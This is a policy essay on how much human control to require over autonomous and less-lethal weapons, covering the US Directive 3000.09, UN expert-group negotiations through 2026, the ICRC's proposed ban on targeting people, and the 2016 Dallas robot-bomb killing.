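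A rule on human control should consider the harm that a person's approval could prevent rather than total harm, because approval only helps when the person would refuse a use that the software would have gone ahead with. Suppose the software in both systems picks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time, which is also an invented number. The lethal system then wrongly attacks someone about once in ten years and causes an average of 0.08 wrongful deaths a year. The less-lethal system wrongly attacks 100 people a year, killing 0.1 of them and disabling one on average.

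If a human reviewer caught every one of those errors, each approval would prevent an average of 0.04 deaths for lethal uses and 0.00005 for less-lethal ones. So if reviewers are scarce, they should spend their time on the lethal system, which is an argument for grading control by severity. But 2,000 approvals a year is fewer than six a day, and a police force that can send officers to 2,000 incidents can probably also assign someone to review each shot before it is fired.

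### The moral case for a line at death

The arithmetic counts a death as a large amount of harm. Many people think death is a different kind of harm, and that this difference alone justifies a special rule.

Their simplest reason is that nobody can undo a wrongful death, whereas someone a robot shocks by mistake can recover, complain and sue. American death-penalty law contains a similar idea. According to the controlling opinion in Woodson v. North Carolina (1976), execution differs in kind from any prison term, however long, and therefore demands a more reliable decision. On this view, requiring a person to approve lethal force provides similar extra reliability.

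But injuries can be irreversible too. A man blinded in both eyes by an impact round will not get his sight back. If the rule exists because some mistakes are permanent, it should also cover permanent injury.

Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that letting an algorithm decide to kill someone violates that person's dignity, because no human has considered whether this particular person should die and the victim has nobody to appeal to. One objection is that a bomb dropped from 10,000 metres offers no chance of appeal either, although a person did decide to drop it. A more serious problem with drawing the line at lethal force is that people can lose their dignity without dying. In Bouyid v Belgium (2015), the European Court of Human Rights held that a police officer who slaps a person in custody can violate the ban on degrading treatment, even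 without causing serious injury. If a slap can violate dignity, so can a machine that shocks a man because it mistook his phone for a gun. Heyns's argument is therefore better suited to a rule covering any use of force against people, whether or not it is lethal.

In *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard start from the premise that designers and commanders cannot foresee everything an autonomous weapon will do. That makes it hard to blame them fairly for an outcome they neither intended nor expected. Taddeo and Blanchard think people can close this gap in responsibility by accepting "meaningful moral responsibility". Others must attribute this responsibility to them fairly, and they must accept it as a judgement on their own character.

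Anyone who accepts responsibility for an autonomous weapon's actions is taking what Taddeo and Blanchard call a moral gambit. They deploy the weapon without knowing all its effects, hope that nothing terrible happens, and agree in advance to take the blame if it does. Taddeo and Blanchard conclude that this gambit is permissible with non-lethal autonomous weapons but not with lethal ones. One natural defence of this distinction is that an officer may risk his own reputation, but using a lethal weapon also risks a stranger's life, and accepting the blame afterwards does not help the stranger.

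The conclusion gives people drafting rules a principled reason to treat lethal and less-lethal weapons differently, but it does not make every stun weapon safe. The gambit concerns unforeseen outcomes, and an electroshock weapon can kill, so the officer is still risking a stranger's life, though death is less likely. To keep their distinction, Taddeo and Blanchard would have to hold either that a small enough risk of killing is acceptable, which turns a difference in kind into one of degree, or that what matters is whether the weapon is meant to kill.

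In a companion paper on definitions from the same year, they describe a lethal autonomous weapon as one with the goal of exerting kinetic force against human beings. By that definition, a drone that fires rubber bullets at people is lethal and a gun that shoots at missiles is not. Citing their argument in support of autonomous rubber bullets would therefore misuse it.

### The word "lethal" in the UN text

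The UN expert group's mandate refers to "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and states have argued about the word "lethal" for a decade. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) lists China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States among those that want to keep the word because it is in the mandate. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland are among those that see no need for it. They point out that the rules of war do not classify weapons by lethality, and that autonomous weapons can also injure people and destroy objects. *Box I* (2025), a statement by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, adds that lethality "is an effect rather than a characteristic" of a weapons system.

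The type of weapon affects how likely death is, though it does not determine the outcome of any single use. A rifle shot can miss and a rubber bullet can kill, but at the same range a rifle bullet is far more likely to kill than a rubber one. Engineers can test for that difference, but they cannot state the risk without also stating the range, the part of the body hit and the sort of person hit. A rule can rely on a weapon's lower risk of death if it also fixes those conditions.

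The chair tried to satisfy both camps. One of his 2025 drafts kept the word "lethal" and defined it as the capacity to kill a person, but that definition was gone by December. The expert group's draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), kept the word but described a lethal autonomous weapon system by its ability to identify, select and engage a target on its own, whether or not a particular use kills anyone.

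The argument returned in the last week of talks, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). South Korea proposed adding "with lethal force" to the main sentence and leaving the clause on non-fatal use unchanged, which it considered faithful to the plain meaning of the mandate. Ireland objected that the addition would upset the compromise. New Zealand worried that it would make the description too narrow, and thought the group would then have to specify that "lethal" referred to what a system could do rather than what happened on a given day. Panama objected that the rules of war protect civilians from injury as well as death.

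Shortly before the group adopted its report, the chair put on record how the group understood the description. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, he said it depends on what a system "is capable of", including the manner of engagement, and not on its purpose or primary function. The group had considered but not adopted proposals to use purpose or function as the test. A robot that carries both a rifle and a tear-gas launcher therefore fits the UN description even if it only ever fires the gas. Directive 3000.03E takes almost the opposite approach, classifying a weapon by what its makers designed it for and how forces mainly use it.

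A drone that can only stun is harder to classify. It met the December description, and only the word "lethal" in the name suggested excluding it. With South Korea's addition of "lethal" to the description itself, the drone would probably be excluded, unless a weapon that occasionally kills counts as "capable of" lethal force. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, gives the agreed description as covering weapons that engage a target "with the use of force", without South Korea's addition, but a translated press report is weak evidence about a single word. Anyone drafting from the final report should copy paragraph 25 from the official text, listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

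The wording makes little difference for police weapons because the convention does not cover riots. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version also narrows the scope from international law as a whole to the rules of war.

### Other ways to sort weapons

A drafter who gives up on "non-lethal" as the dividing line has several alternatives, and they rank weapons differently.

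| Weapon | Target | Serious harm to foresee | People exposed by one use | Can the operator stop the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle on a drone | Person | Death | One, plus anyone behind | No |
| Electroshock dart | Person | Head injury or death, often from a fall | One | Yes, by cutting the current |
| Tear gas from a robot | Usually a crowd | Lung injury, or death in a closed space | Dozens or hundreds | No |
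| Ship's gun against a missile | Object | Death of anyone in the line of fire | Usually nobody | Only by ending the burst |
| Jammer against a small drone | Object | Injury when the drone falls | Anyone underneath | Yes, though the drone may already be falling |

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) bases its proposed ban on targeting humans on whether a weapon targets people or objects. The ban would cover autonomous weapons triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, and those whose target profile represents people. An inspector could check this before anyone fires the weapon by examining what its sensors respond to, without having to predict how badly it would hurt someone. The rule would also treat stun darts and rifles alike, which is consistent with the argument from dignity.

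The weakness of treating force against objects more leniently is that objects often have people in them. The ICRC's proposal to limit targets to objects that are military by nature would reduce that risk. It would rule out, for example, a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning but is carrying ordinary passengers again when a weapon strikes it. A tank is much less likely to be put to civilian use, though it still has a crew. American policy also treats some force against equipment more leniently, but only if the force is non-lethal and non-kinetic, such as jamming.

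Grading weapons by the severity of their harm would put permanent blindness close to death, which fits the argument from irreversibility. In 1995, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons went further and agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently. A soldier may shoot and kill an enemy fighter but may not use such a laser on him, so a nonlethal weapon can still be too cruel to use with any amount of human control.

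Whether a weapon's effect is reversible depends on where the target is. The Department of Defense judges reversibility by how much time and effort the target needs to recover. A man on a lawn may get up a minute after an electric shock, but the man on the roof in the earlier example may fall off after the same shock from the same weapon. A laboratory therefore cannot certify the effect as reversible without knowing where people will use the weapon.

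Ranking weapons by the number of people exposed moves tear gas from near the bottom of the list to near the top. The December draft proposed limiting the number of engagements a system could undertake on its own, along with their duration and area. A limit on engagements would do little to reduce exposure to gas, since one canister may count as a single engagement and still reach a hundred people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. A rule for area weapons therefore has to account for the number of people within reach.

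**Ability to adjust or stop the force.** Nobody can call back a bullet or a cloud of gas, so human control over the force ends when the weapon fires, and a supervisor on the loop has to step in before then. An electroshock weapon typically delivers current for five seconds per trigger pull, and an operator who notices a mistake can cut it short.

The same feature lets an operator or a program keep shocking a person. The Police Executive Research Forum, an American police research body, warned in 2011 guidelines that more than 15 seconds of shock in total may increase the risk of death or serious injury. If a rule required approval only for the first shock, software could deliver the fourth by itself. Each further shock is a new use of force and needs its own decision.

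The most workable classification starts with whether the weapon's target profile includes people. If it does, a "less-lethal" label should not exempt the weapon from human approval, because its lethality depends on how it is aimed and how long it is used. If the target is an object, whoever drafts the rules still has to consider who may be inside or underneath it. More lethal weapons can then face stricter requirements, such as approval by a more senior person. A manufacturer that wants a lower risk of death taken into account should have to specify the range, setting and kind of person for which testing supports that claim.

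## Setting human control for weapons used in armed conflict

The US military has had a written procedure for approving autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, officials answer a series of questions about a proposed weapon, including whether it targets people, and the answers determine who has to approve it. The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, contrary to a common belief.

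### What the directive covers and requires

The directive covers weapons that apply "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic, force". Kinetic force works by physical impact, as a bullet does, while jamming a radio is non-kinetic. The directive therefore covers a robot that stuns people as well as a missile. It excludes cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers to the target, and mines. A mine that explodes under whoever steps on it is arguably the oldest autonomous weapon, but other policies cover mines. The directive binds only the Department of Defense, so it does not apply to police forces.

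The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. The chair of the UN expert group made the same distinction. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find possible targets, rank them, time the shot and guide the munition. The definition is looser than requiring a human in the loop, because one selection can cover a whole formation and many engagements.

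Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive never defines "appropriate", and American officials have defended the vagueness by arguing that the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and setting. The requirement also covers the use of force in general rather than each engagement, so a commander could meet it by studying a weapon's test results, choosing where and when to switch the weapon on, and then letting it fire on its own.

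A standard this open would mean little by itself, but the directive adds requirements that engineers can test. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intent. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for further input. Its controls must show clearly which actions are the operator's and which are the system's, and trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

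### Senior review and its four exemptions

Three senior US officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The first approval comes from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the US military. For the second approval, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

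Reviewers check at the first review, among other things, that the design limits engagements in time and area and accounts for the risk to anyone who is not a target. At the second, they check that tests have confirmed this, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

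The US Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from this review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
2. Autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and that engage equipment, for local defence against attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise. They must be protecting a base with people in it, or a ship or vehicle with people aboard.
3. Autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and that engage equipment in order to defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles.
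4. Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment.

Exempt weapons skip only the senior review. They still need testing, a legal review and a design that allows for appropriate human judgment.

All three exemptions for autonomous weapons require the target to be equipment ("materiel" in the directive). The weapon must also either have a supervisor and a defensive purpose, or use force that is both non-lethal and non-kinetic. A non-lethal weapon aimed at people is therefore not exempt, even with a supervisor.

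### A gun, a jammer and a crowd-dispersal robot

Three examples show how these conditions work together. The first is a ship's gun, such as the Phalanx, that shoots down missiles while a sailor watches. The second is a jammer that automatically cuts the control signal of any hostile drone near a base. The third is a hypothetical robot that detects people crossing a line outside the base and turns a heat beam on them. The US military has built such a beam, the Active Denial System, which heats the skin painfully, but people operate it.

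| Question | Missile-defence gun | Drone jammer | Crowd-dispersal robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an operator select each target or specific group? | No | No | No |
| Is the target equipment? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does an operator supervise? | Yes | Not necessarily | Makes no difference |
| Is the force non-lethal and non-kinetic? | No | Yes | Yes, but makes no difference |
| Does it need senior review? | No, under exemption 2 | No, under exemption 4 | Yes, twice |

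The gun would need senior review if nobody supervised it, or if its crew wanted it to fire automatically at swimmers. If the navy moved it to an uncrewed ship, it could still be exempt from review under the third exemption. An aircraft counts as equipment even with a pilot inside, so an exempt weapon can still kill people.

The jammer needs no supervisor. If the base replaced it with a small drone that rams intruders, the force would be kinetic, and the new weapon would need a supervisor and a defensive role to stay exempt. The exemption does not depend on where a jammed drone falls. A drone that falls on a busy street may kill someone, even though the directive classes the force used as non-lethal, so officials have to address that risk through testing and legal review.

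The robot has the mildest effect of the three on its target, yet it is the only one that requires review by senior officials. If a soldier marked a crowd on a screen and the robot then aimed at each person in turn, the manufacturer could argue that the crowd was a specific target group, which would make the robot semi-autonomous and exempt from that review. The directive's examples of such groups are aircraft, tanks and ships, so it is unclear whether the argument would succeed. It should fail, because the tanks in an enemy formation are all lawful targets, while a crowd may include both someone throwing a petrol bomb and someone trying to leave. A rule on the use of force against people could prevent this argument by requiring an operator to select individuals.

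### How the directive changed between 2012 and 2023

The original version, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had three exemptions. The one for local defence allowed supervised weapons to select targets, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The 2023 version instead limits this exemption to "materiel targets", with much the same effect. It also adds an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and allows the defending weapon to be outside the base it protects.

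The older text also required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles so that, if communications failed, the weapon would not start choosing targets that no operator had selected. The 2023 text drops this rule and leaves the problem to its general requirements on testing and failure. It does deny the semi-autonomous exemption to any weapon with a mode in which it is *meant* to act autonomously, so a drone built to choose targets by itself once its link fails would still need senior review.

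Waivers have become somewhat broader. In 2012 the deputy secretary could waive the review requirements except the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, although another paragraph still requires legal reviews.

Other changes made the directive stricter. The 2012 text required a weapon to finish its engagements within the intended time, and the 2023 text adds the intended area. The senior officials must now also consider risks to people and objects that are not targets, and confirm that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings after it enters service.

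The Department can change the directive without asking Congress. A 2023 act requires it to tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, and a 2024 act requires yearly reports on which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Neither act sets a minimum level of human control. Anyone relying on the 2023 text of the directive should check for a later revision or a newer act.

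### Why armies resist approving every shot

The simplest rule for war would be to require a human in the loop for every engagement. Armed forces object that speed, saturation attacks and jamming make this impractical.

A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying 5 metres above the waves when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in about 93 seconds, and at 900 metres a second, in about 31. That may be enough time to approve one shot from a long-range interceptor. But a gun used as the last defence has to hit the missile in roughly the final 1,500 metres, which the slower missile covers in five seconds and the faster one in less than two.

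Saturation attacks make it harder for a person to approve every shot. If 20 drones reach a base within a minute, and an operator takes ten seconds to look at each one and approve a shot, one operator can handle six. Four operators could handle all 20, but not 100, and the attacker can probably buy drones more cheaply than the defender can train operators.

A remotely operated weapon needs a link to its operator. If the enemy jams that link, a weapon that needs the operator's approval cannot fire, so an enemy with good jammers could disable a whole fleet of drones without shooting any down.

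Speed, saturation and jamming are good arguments for autonomy, but they support less of it than they may seem to. Speed and saturation are mainly problems for defenders against incoming objects. An attacker usually chooses when to strike, and infantry approach far more slowly than those objects do. To counter jamming, both sides in Ukraine have flown drones on long fibre-optic cables, which radio jammers can't affect, and have fitted others with software that follows a target the pilot has already chosen. In both cases a person still selects the target. An army can also program a drone to return, land or continue to the chosen target if it loses its link. It needs a weapon that selects its own targets only if none of these options would work.

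### Limits in place of approval

Where approving each shot is impossible, people can exercise judgment earlier by limiting what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the UN expert group asked states in 2025 whether people could, in some situations, exercise judgment and control more indirectly, before the system selects a target. In the 2026 session, a delegation similarly argued that the essential question was who determines the target, not the moment of engagement, according to the United Nations transcript.

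A hypothetical example shows how much these limits can achieve. An army releases drones over a 20-square-kilometre valley to destroy enemy missile launchers. There are 40 civilian lorries in the valley, and 30 more arrive every hour. The software mistakes one lorry in a hundred for a launcher, so the expected number of wrongful strikes is one-hundredth of the number of lorries it examines.

| | Whole valley for five hours | A tenth of the valley for half an hour |
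|---|---|---|
| Lorries there at the start | 40 | 4 |
| Lorries that arrive | 150 | 1.5 |
| Expected wrongful strikes | 1.9 | 0.055 |

The limits reduce the expected number of wrongful strikes by a factor of about 35, assuming traffic spreads evenly over the valley. If the smaller area contains the only road, 15 lorries will arrive in the half hour, and the limits will reduce the expected number only tenfold.

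Limiting the types of target a weapon can attack lowers its error rate. A drone that homes in on the signal of a military radar is much less likely to mistake a civilian vehicle for a target than one that looks for lorry-shaped objects, because civilian vehicles don't usually emit that signal.

The calculation uses an average error rate, but software tends to make the same mistake repeatedly. If a local water company's lorries look like launchers, the drones may attack every one of them. A cap of two engagements would stop the drones after the second attack. The directive limits time and area but sets no such cap.

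Time limits also matter for legal reasons. A commander's judgment that the expected civilian harm is not excessive depends on the information available when the judgment is made. A commander who releases a weapon at noon because a road is empty does not know who will be on it at five. The weapon's permission to attack should expire before the facts that justified the attack are likely to change.

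When the targets are missiles, radars or other military equipment, these limits are a reasonable substitute for having a human approve each engagement. They work best with a human on the loop who can call off the attack, although people are often poor at noticing a machine's mistakes. An army that cannot keep a supervisor in contact with the weapon should restrict it to a smaller area and a shorter time.

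### Why the limits fail when people are the targets

A radar that is a lawful target now will almost certainly still be one in half an hour, but a soldier can stop being one in two seconds by dropping his rifle and raising his hands, or by being too badly wounded to fight. No limit on where or how long a weapon operates is tight enough to deal with that, because the change is in the soldier himself.

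Programmers also have no reliable description of a fighter to give the software. Carrying a rifle is not enough, since farmers may carry rifles and army medics may carry weapons to defend themselves and their patients. Even where fighters wear uniforms, a uniform is not enough either, because soldiers too badly wounded to fight still wear theirs and must not be attacked.

Even if an army used these weapons only where there are no civilians, they could kill people who should not be attacked. The fortified strip between North and South Korea seems ideal for such weapons because people rarely enter it without permission, but North Koreans sometimes cross it to defect, as a soldier did in August 2024. A sentry gun there could have killed him even if its limits had been perfectly drawn.

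A ban is harder to justify for attacks on trenches, because armies may lawfully shell a trench full of enemy troops even though artillery also kills wounded and surrendering soldiers. Supporters of a ban would need to explain why a drone that can at least detect its target should face a stricter rule than a shell that cannot.

The law forbids directing an attack at someone who has surrendered or is out of action. Gunners aim at a defended position and may not know that one man in it has given up, whereas an anti-personnel drone picks out that man and attacks him individually. The problem grows as the attack continues, because a growing share of the soldiers left in the position will be wounded or trying to surrender. A drone pilot can respond to an attempt to surrender. In May 2023, near Bakhmut in Ukraine, a Russian soldier gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up, and its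 operators guided him to Ukrainian lines.

Software may be able to recognise surrender one day, but limits on area, time and number don't solve the problem, so an army that wants autonomous weapons to target people needs another safeguard. The obvious one is to have a person approve each engagement, but then the weapon is no longer autonomous. Making the weapon less lethal reduces the harm from a mistake, but the weapon would still attack people whom the law protects.

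### The Red Cross proposal and the case for existing law

The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion and wants to put it in a treaty. It says that in almost any realistic combat it can envisage, using autonomous weapons against people would create a significant risk of violations. Its proposed ban is worded much like the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The new treaty would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.

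The Red Cross's reasons also include the risk that, once armies have weapons that target people autonomously, police and other security forces will use them and armed groups will acquire or modify them. Police use would probably violate the human-rights rule that force must be a last resort. A military rule that permits such weapons could therefore affect places that are not at war.

The Red Cross proposal would treat the ship's gun much as the American procedure does, as long as the gun was firing at missiles. If the treaty covered weapons meant only to hurt or stun, it would ban the crowd-dispersal robot, whereas the American procedure would refer it to senior officials for review.

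The Red Cross limit is difficult to apply to defence against drones. Many of the drones that armies use started as commercial quadcopters, which are military objectives because of how the enemy uses them, not by nature. A strict reading of the limit could prevent a base from automatically shooting down a commercial drone that was directing artillery fire at it. Fitting a bomb to the drone might make it military by nature, but a defender may not be able to see the bomb. An exception for uncrewed aircraft approaching a defended position would fix this without weakening protection for people.

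Russia and the United States oppose binding new rules. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting for the treaty's review conference, records Russia's reasons. The Russian delegate said that international humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He called human control important for complying with the law but wanted each state to decide how to exercise it. He also thought the weapons could reduce harm.

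The United States has likewise argued for years that existing law is enough and that better targeting can spare civilians. This argument has some merit. The law already forbids attacks on civilians and on soldiers who have surrendered, whatever weapon an army uses, and it forbids using a weapon among them if the weapon cannot distinguish them from lawful targets. A ban on a type of technology would also stay in force even if weapons of that type later made fewer targeting mistakes than a tired young soldier.

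The main difficulty with relying on existing law is that each government judges its own weapons, usually in secret. Two armies could test the same drone, reach opposite conclusions about whether it recognises surrender well enough, and both claim to be following the law. Outsiders would learn which army was right only after the drone had caused casualties. At the same meeting, Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. A ban on targeting people is much easier to check because inspectors need only examine the sensors.

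Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to do while nobody knows how well the software works. The American and Russian approach permits a weapon unless someone shows that it cannot comply with the law, and leaves that judgment to the weapon's owner. The Red Cross would prohibit the most dangerous kind until states agree to change the rule. The Red Cross has the better case where people are the targets, because the owner has strong reasons to be optimistic and the people at risk have no say. Its case is weaker where the targets are equipment, because limits on area and time can provide most of the necessary control.

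### What the UN experts agreed in September 2026

The expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented the agreed text at the September preparatory meeting, the week after its adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, he said it requires control and human judgment to ensure that states comply with international law applicable in armed conflict, and sets out how people exercise that control and judgment. It also contains measures on responsibility, accountability and reducing risk over a weapon's lifetime. The group recommended that the treaty's members endorse these elements and decide by consensus how to continue the work.

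The order of the words "human", "judgment" and "control" may matter. The December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". On the evening of 4 September, Türkiye's delegate referred instead to "control and human judgment", according to the automatic United Nations transcript. If the final report uses that order, "human" describes only the judgment, and a government could argue that software may exercise the control. Negotiators knew about this problem. According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore thanked Ireland in the last week for its work on the link between control and judgment "as exercised by a human". An automatic transcript of a speech is poor evidence of a treaty text, so here too drafters should check the official report.

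Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no standard beyond existing law and does not demand constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. In its view, the text also leaves room for autonomous functions within a mission that a person has authorised. Its statement does not bind other states, but it shows how little may change for a government that reads the text narrowly.

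Later drafts dropped some stricter provisions. The restriction to objects that are military by nature was in the December draft but was gone by July, and the ICRC complained about this in August. The group made more cuts at the end. Austria said that these included important paragraphs and that a few delegations had brought partly fundamental changes "at last minute", but it did not name the paragraphs or the delegations.

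The final report may have weakened or removed a paragraph requiring weapons to be predictable. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said in the last week of talks that the paragraph's terms were a problem for some delegations and essential for others, and asked them not to get stuck on whether to delete it. His later summary mentions a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects, but does not mention predictability. Comparing the final report with the drafts of 7 July and 3 September, all listed by UNODA, would settle the question.

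### The October vote and the November mandate

In October 2026, 163 states voted in the General Assembly's disarmament committee for a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, 2026). A year earlier, 156 states had supported a more cautious resolution, which asked the expert group to complete its work "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025). Such resolutions are not binding, and the states that voted no include some of the leading developers of these weapons.

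The treaty's review conference met in Geneva in November. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted it to give governments one year to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. TPR's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the proposal failed because the conference decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block an agreement.

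Early on 21 November the conference settled on a weaker mandate. Yeni Şafak reports the conference's president as saying that members chose "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". TPR gives the word as "elaborate", but the difference may only be one of translation, since Yeni Şafak was relying on a Swiss broadcaster. Anews reports that the expert group now has two years to produce an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol.

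The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one. Both reactions are fair, since the stated goal of the talks is now an instrument, but governments that oppose binding rules can still block them. The United States or Russia, for example, could keep a ban on targeting people out of the text in 2028. A government that wants its forces to follow such a ban before then will have to adopt it in national law or military policy.

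## Setting human control for lethal force by police

The Geneva talks do not cover policing, so the rules on armed police robots come from human-rights law, national law and local policy. In an emergency, a single police chief can decide whether to use one, as happened in Dallas in July 2016, when police killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a remotely operated robot. People controlled every step, yet lawyers still disagree about whether the police needed to kill him.

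### The Dallas standoff

Just before 9 p.m. on 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old army veteran, began shooting at police officers who were guarding a protest march. He killed five officers and wounded nine others and two civilians. According to Police1's *Timeline*, officers followed a trail of blood into El Centro College and cornered him in a hallway. The standoff lasted from about 9.15 p.m. until 1.28 a.m.

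A police negotiator, Larry Gordon, talked to Johnson for most of that time. Johnson laughed about the officers he had killed, said he wanted to kill more, and falsely claimed to have planted explosives around the city. He and the police fired more than 200 rounds during the standoff.

*Standoff* (Thompson, 2020), a book about the attack, describes how the city's SWAT team looked for a way to end it. By about 10 p.m., the team had cornered Johnson in an alcove on the second floor. Its members and commanders considered several options before choosing the bomb.

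| Option | Why they rejected it |
|---|---|
| Wait for him to give up | Police thought it too dangerous |
| Tear gas | Many officers had no gas masks, Johnson might have had one, and he would probably come out shooting |
| Fire heavy rifles through the wall | They did not know exactly where he was, and students or teachers might still be in the building |
| Open a hole in a wall for a sniper | Johnson heard an officer trying a door nearby, and the chief thought a sniper would expose more officers |
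| Drop the ceiling on him | It would take a giant bomb |
| Send a robot with a shotgun | The robot was slow, and he could disable it before it fired |

Jeremy Borchardt, the officer who proposed the bomb, wanted to use about a pound of explosive. His sergeant objected at first, because the team normally used a few grams to open doors. The blast could injure officers, and if they pulled back and the device failed, Johnson might escape and kill more people. Borchardt answered that the team already had authority to use deadly force and that this authority was not limited to guns.

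Police chief David Brown approved the plan, which he said his officers had improvised in 15 or 20 minutes. In DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016), Brown said his only guidance to them on the explosive was "Don't bring the building down."

Borchardt drove the robot down the hallway while Gordon kept Johnson talking so he would not notice its hum. According to the Dallas Observer, Brown later said the first attempt to detonate the charge failed. Officers then used a backup remote detonator, and the explosion killed Johnson.

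### Whether the police had to kill him then

While Johnson was shooting in the street, police could lawfully have killed him under any of the rules on force. The legality of killing him is in doubt from about 10 p.m., when the team had him cornered, to 1.28 a.m.

Enemark (2021) explains in *Armed Drones and Ethical Policing* that, for the former UN rapporteur Christof Heyns, necessity limits when police may use force, as well as what kind and how much. In his view, police may use force only if they need to act at once against a threat that will materialise within "seconds, not hours".

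The timing test is the hardest one for the Dallas police to meet. Brown acted because he feared Johnson "would charge us and take out many more" officers, according to Police Magazine's *Dallas Chief Details Why Gunman was Killed with Bomb, Dismisses Critics* (2016). His fear was reasonable, since officers could see only a sliver of the hallway and Borchardt thought that if Johnson came out shooting, it would be a draw at best. Waiting for him to charge risked another officer's death.

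But the police also made waiting safer. They built a wall of bulletproof panels, darkened their position, and put a robot with a camera in the hallway so they could move further back and still get a second or two of warning. Each of these measures weakened the case for killing Johnson immediately. He was also bleeding, so waiting may have favored the police, although they could not know how badly he was hurt.

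Johnson was an immediate threat if he was still shooting at officers at 1 a.m., but probably not if he had been quiet for two hours. The Police1 timeline gives only a total for the whole standoff, not the time of his last shot. CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* reports that the authorities refused requests for ballistic reports and transcripts of the negotiations while the investigation was open.

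A critic writing for Common Dreams (2016) argued that the robot could have carried tear gas instead of a bomb, as a robot did for police in Albuquerque in 2014. The shortage of gas masks is a weak objection, since officers had more than three hours to fetch some. A stronger objection is that the gas might have driven Johnson out shooting.

Gordon said in NBC DFW's *Lead SWAT Negotiator Shares Details of Conversation With July 7 Shooter* that he had to keep Johnson in position until the team worked out what to do with him, so it is also not quite right that police turned to the bomb because negotiations had failed. Johnson had hours to surrender, but police never gave him the chance to do so after a warning that a bomb was coming. The UN's Basic Principles allow police to skip a warning that would put someone in danger, and a warning about the bomb might have led Johnson to shoot the robot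 or run.

The amount of force is harder to judge. An explosives expert told CNN that a pound of this explosive does more damage to a body indoors than in the open (*How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way*, 2016). The blast hurt nobody else, but two students were hiding in the building that night, and police brought them out only in the morning. When the officers ruled out firing through the walls, they recognised that people might still be inside, and the same concern applied to a bomb.

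When the first detonation failed, someone had to decide whether to try again. If Johnson had thrown down his rifle in the meantime, Brown's approval would no longer have justified killing him. A rule that requires a commander's approval should therefore also require whoever fires the weapon to check, just beforehand, that the threat still exists.

Johnson's killing is hard to defend under human-rights standards on the public evidence, mainly because the police had contained him for so long. It is much easier to defend under the looser American test of reasonableness.

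### What the grand jury and the lawyers concluded

In January 2018 a grand jury, which decides whether there is enough evidence for a criminal trial, declined to charge any of the officers. It did not rule on whether the police could have waited or whether the killing met human-rights standards, so its decision is weak support for using robots this way again.

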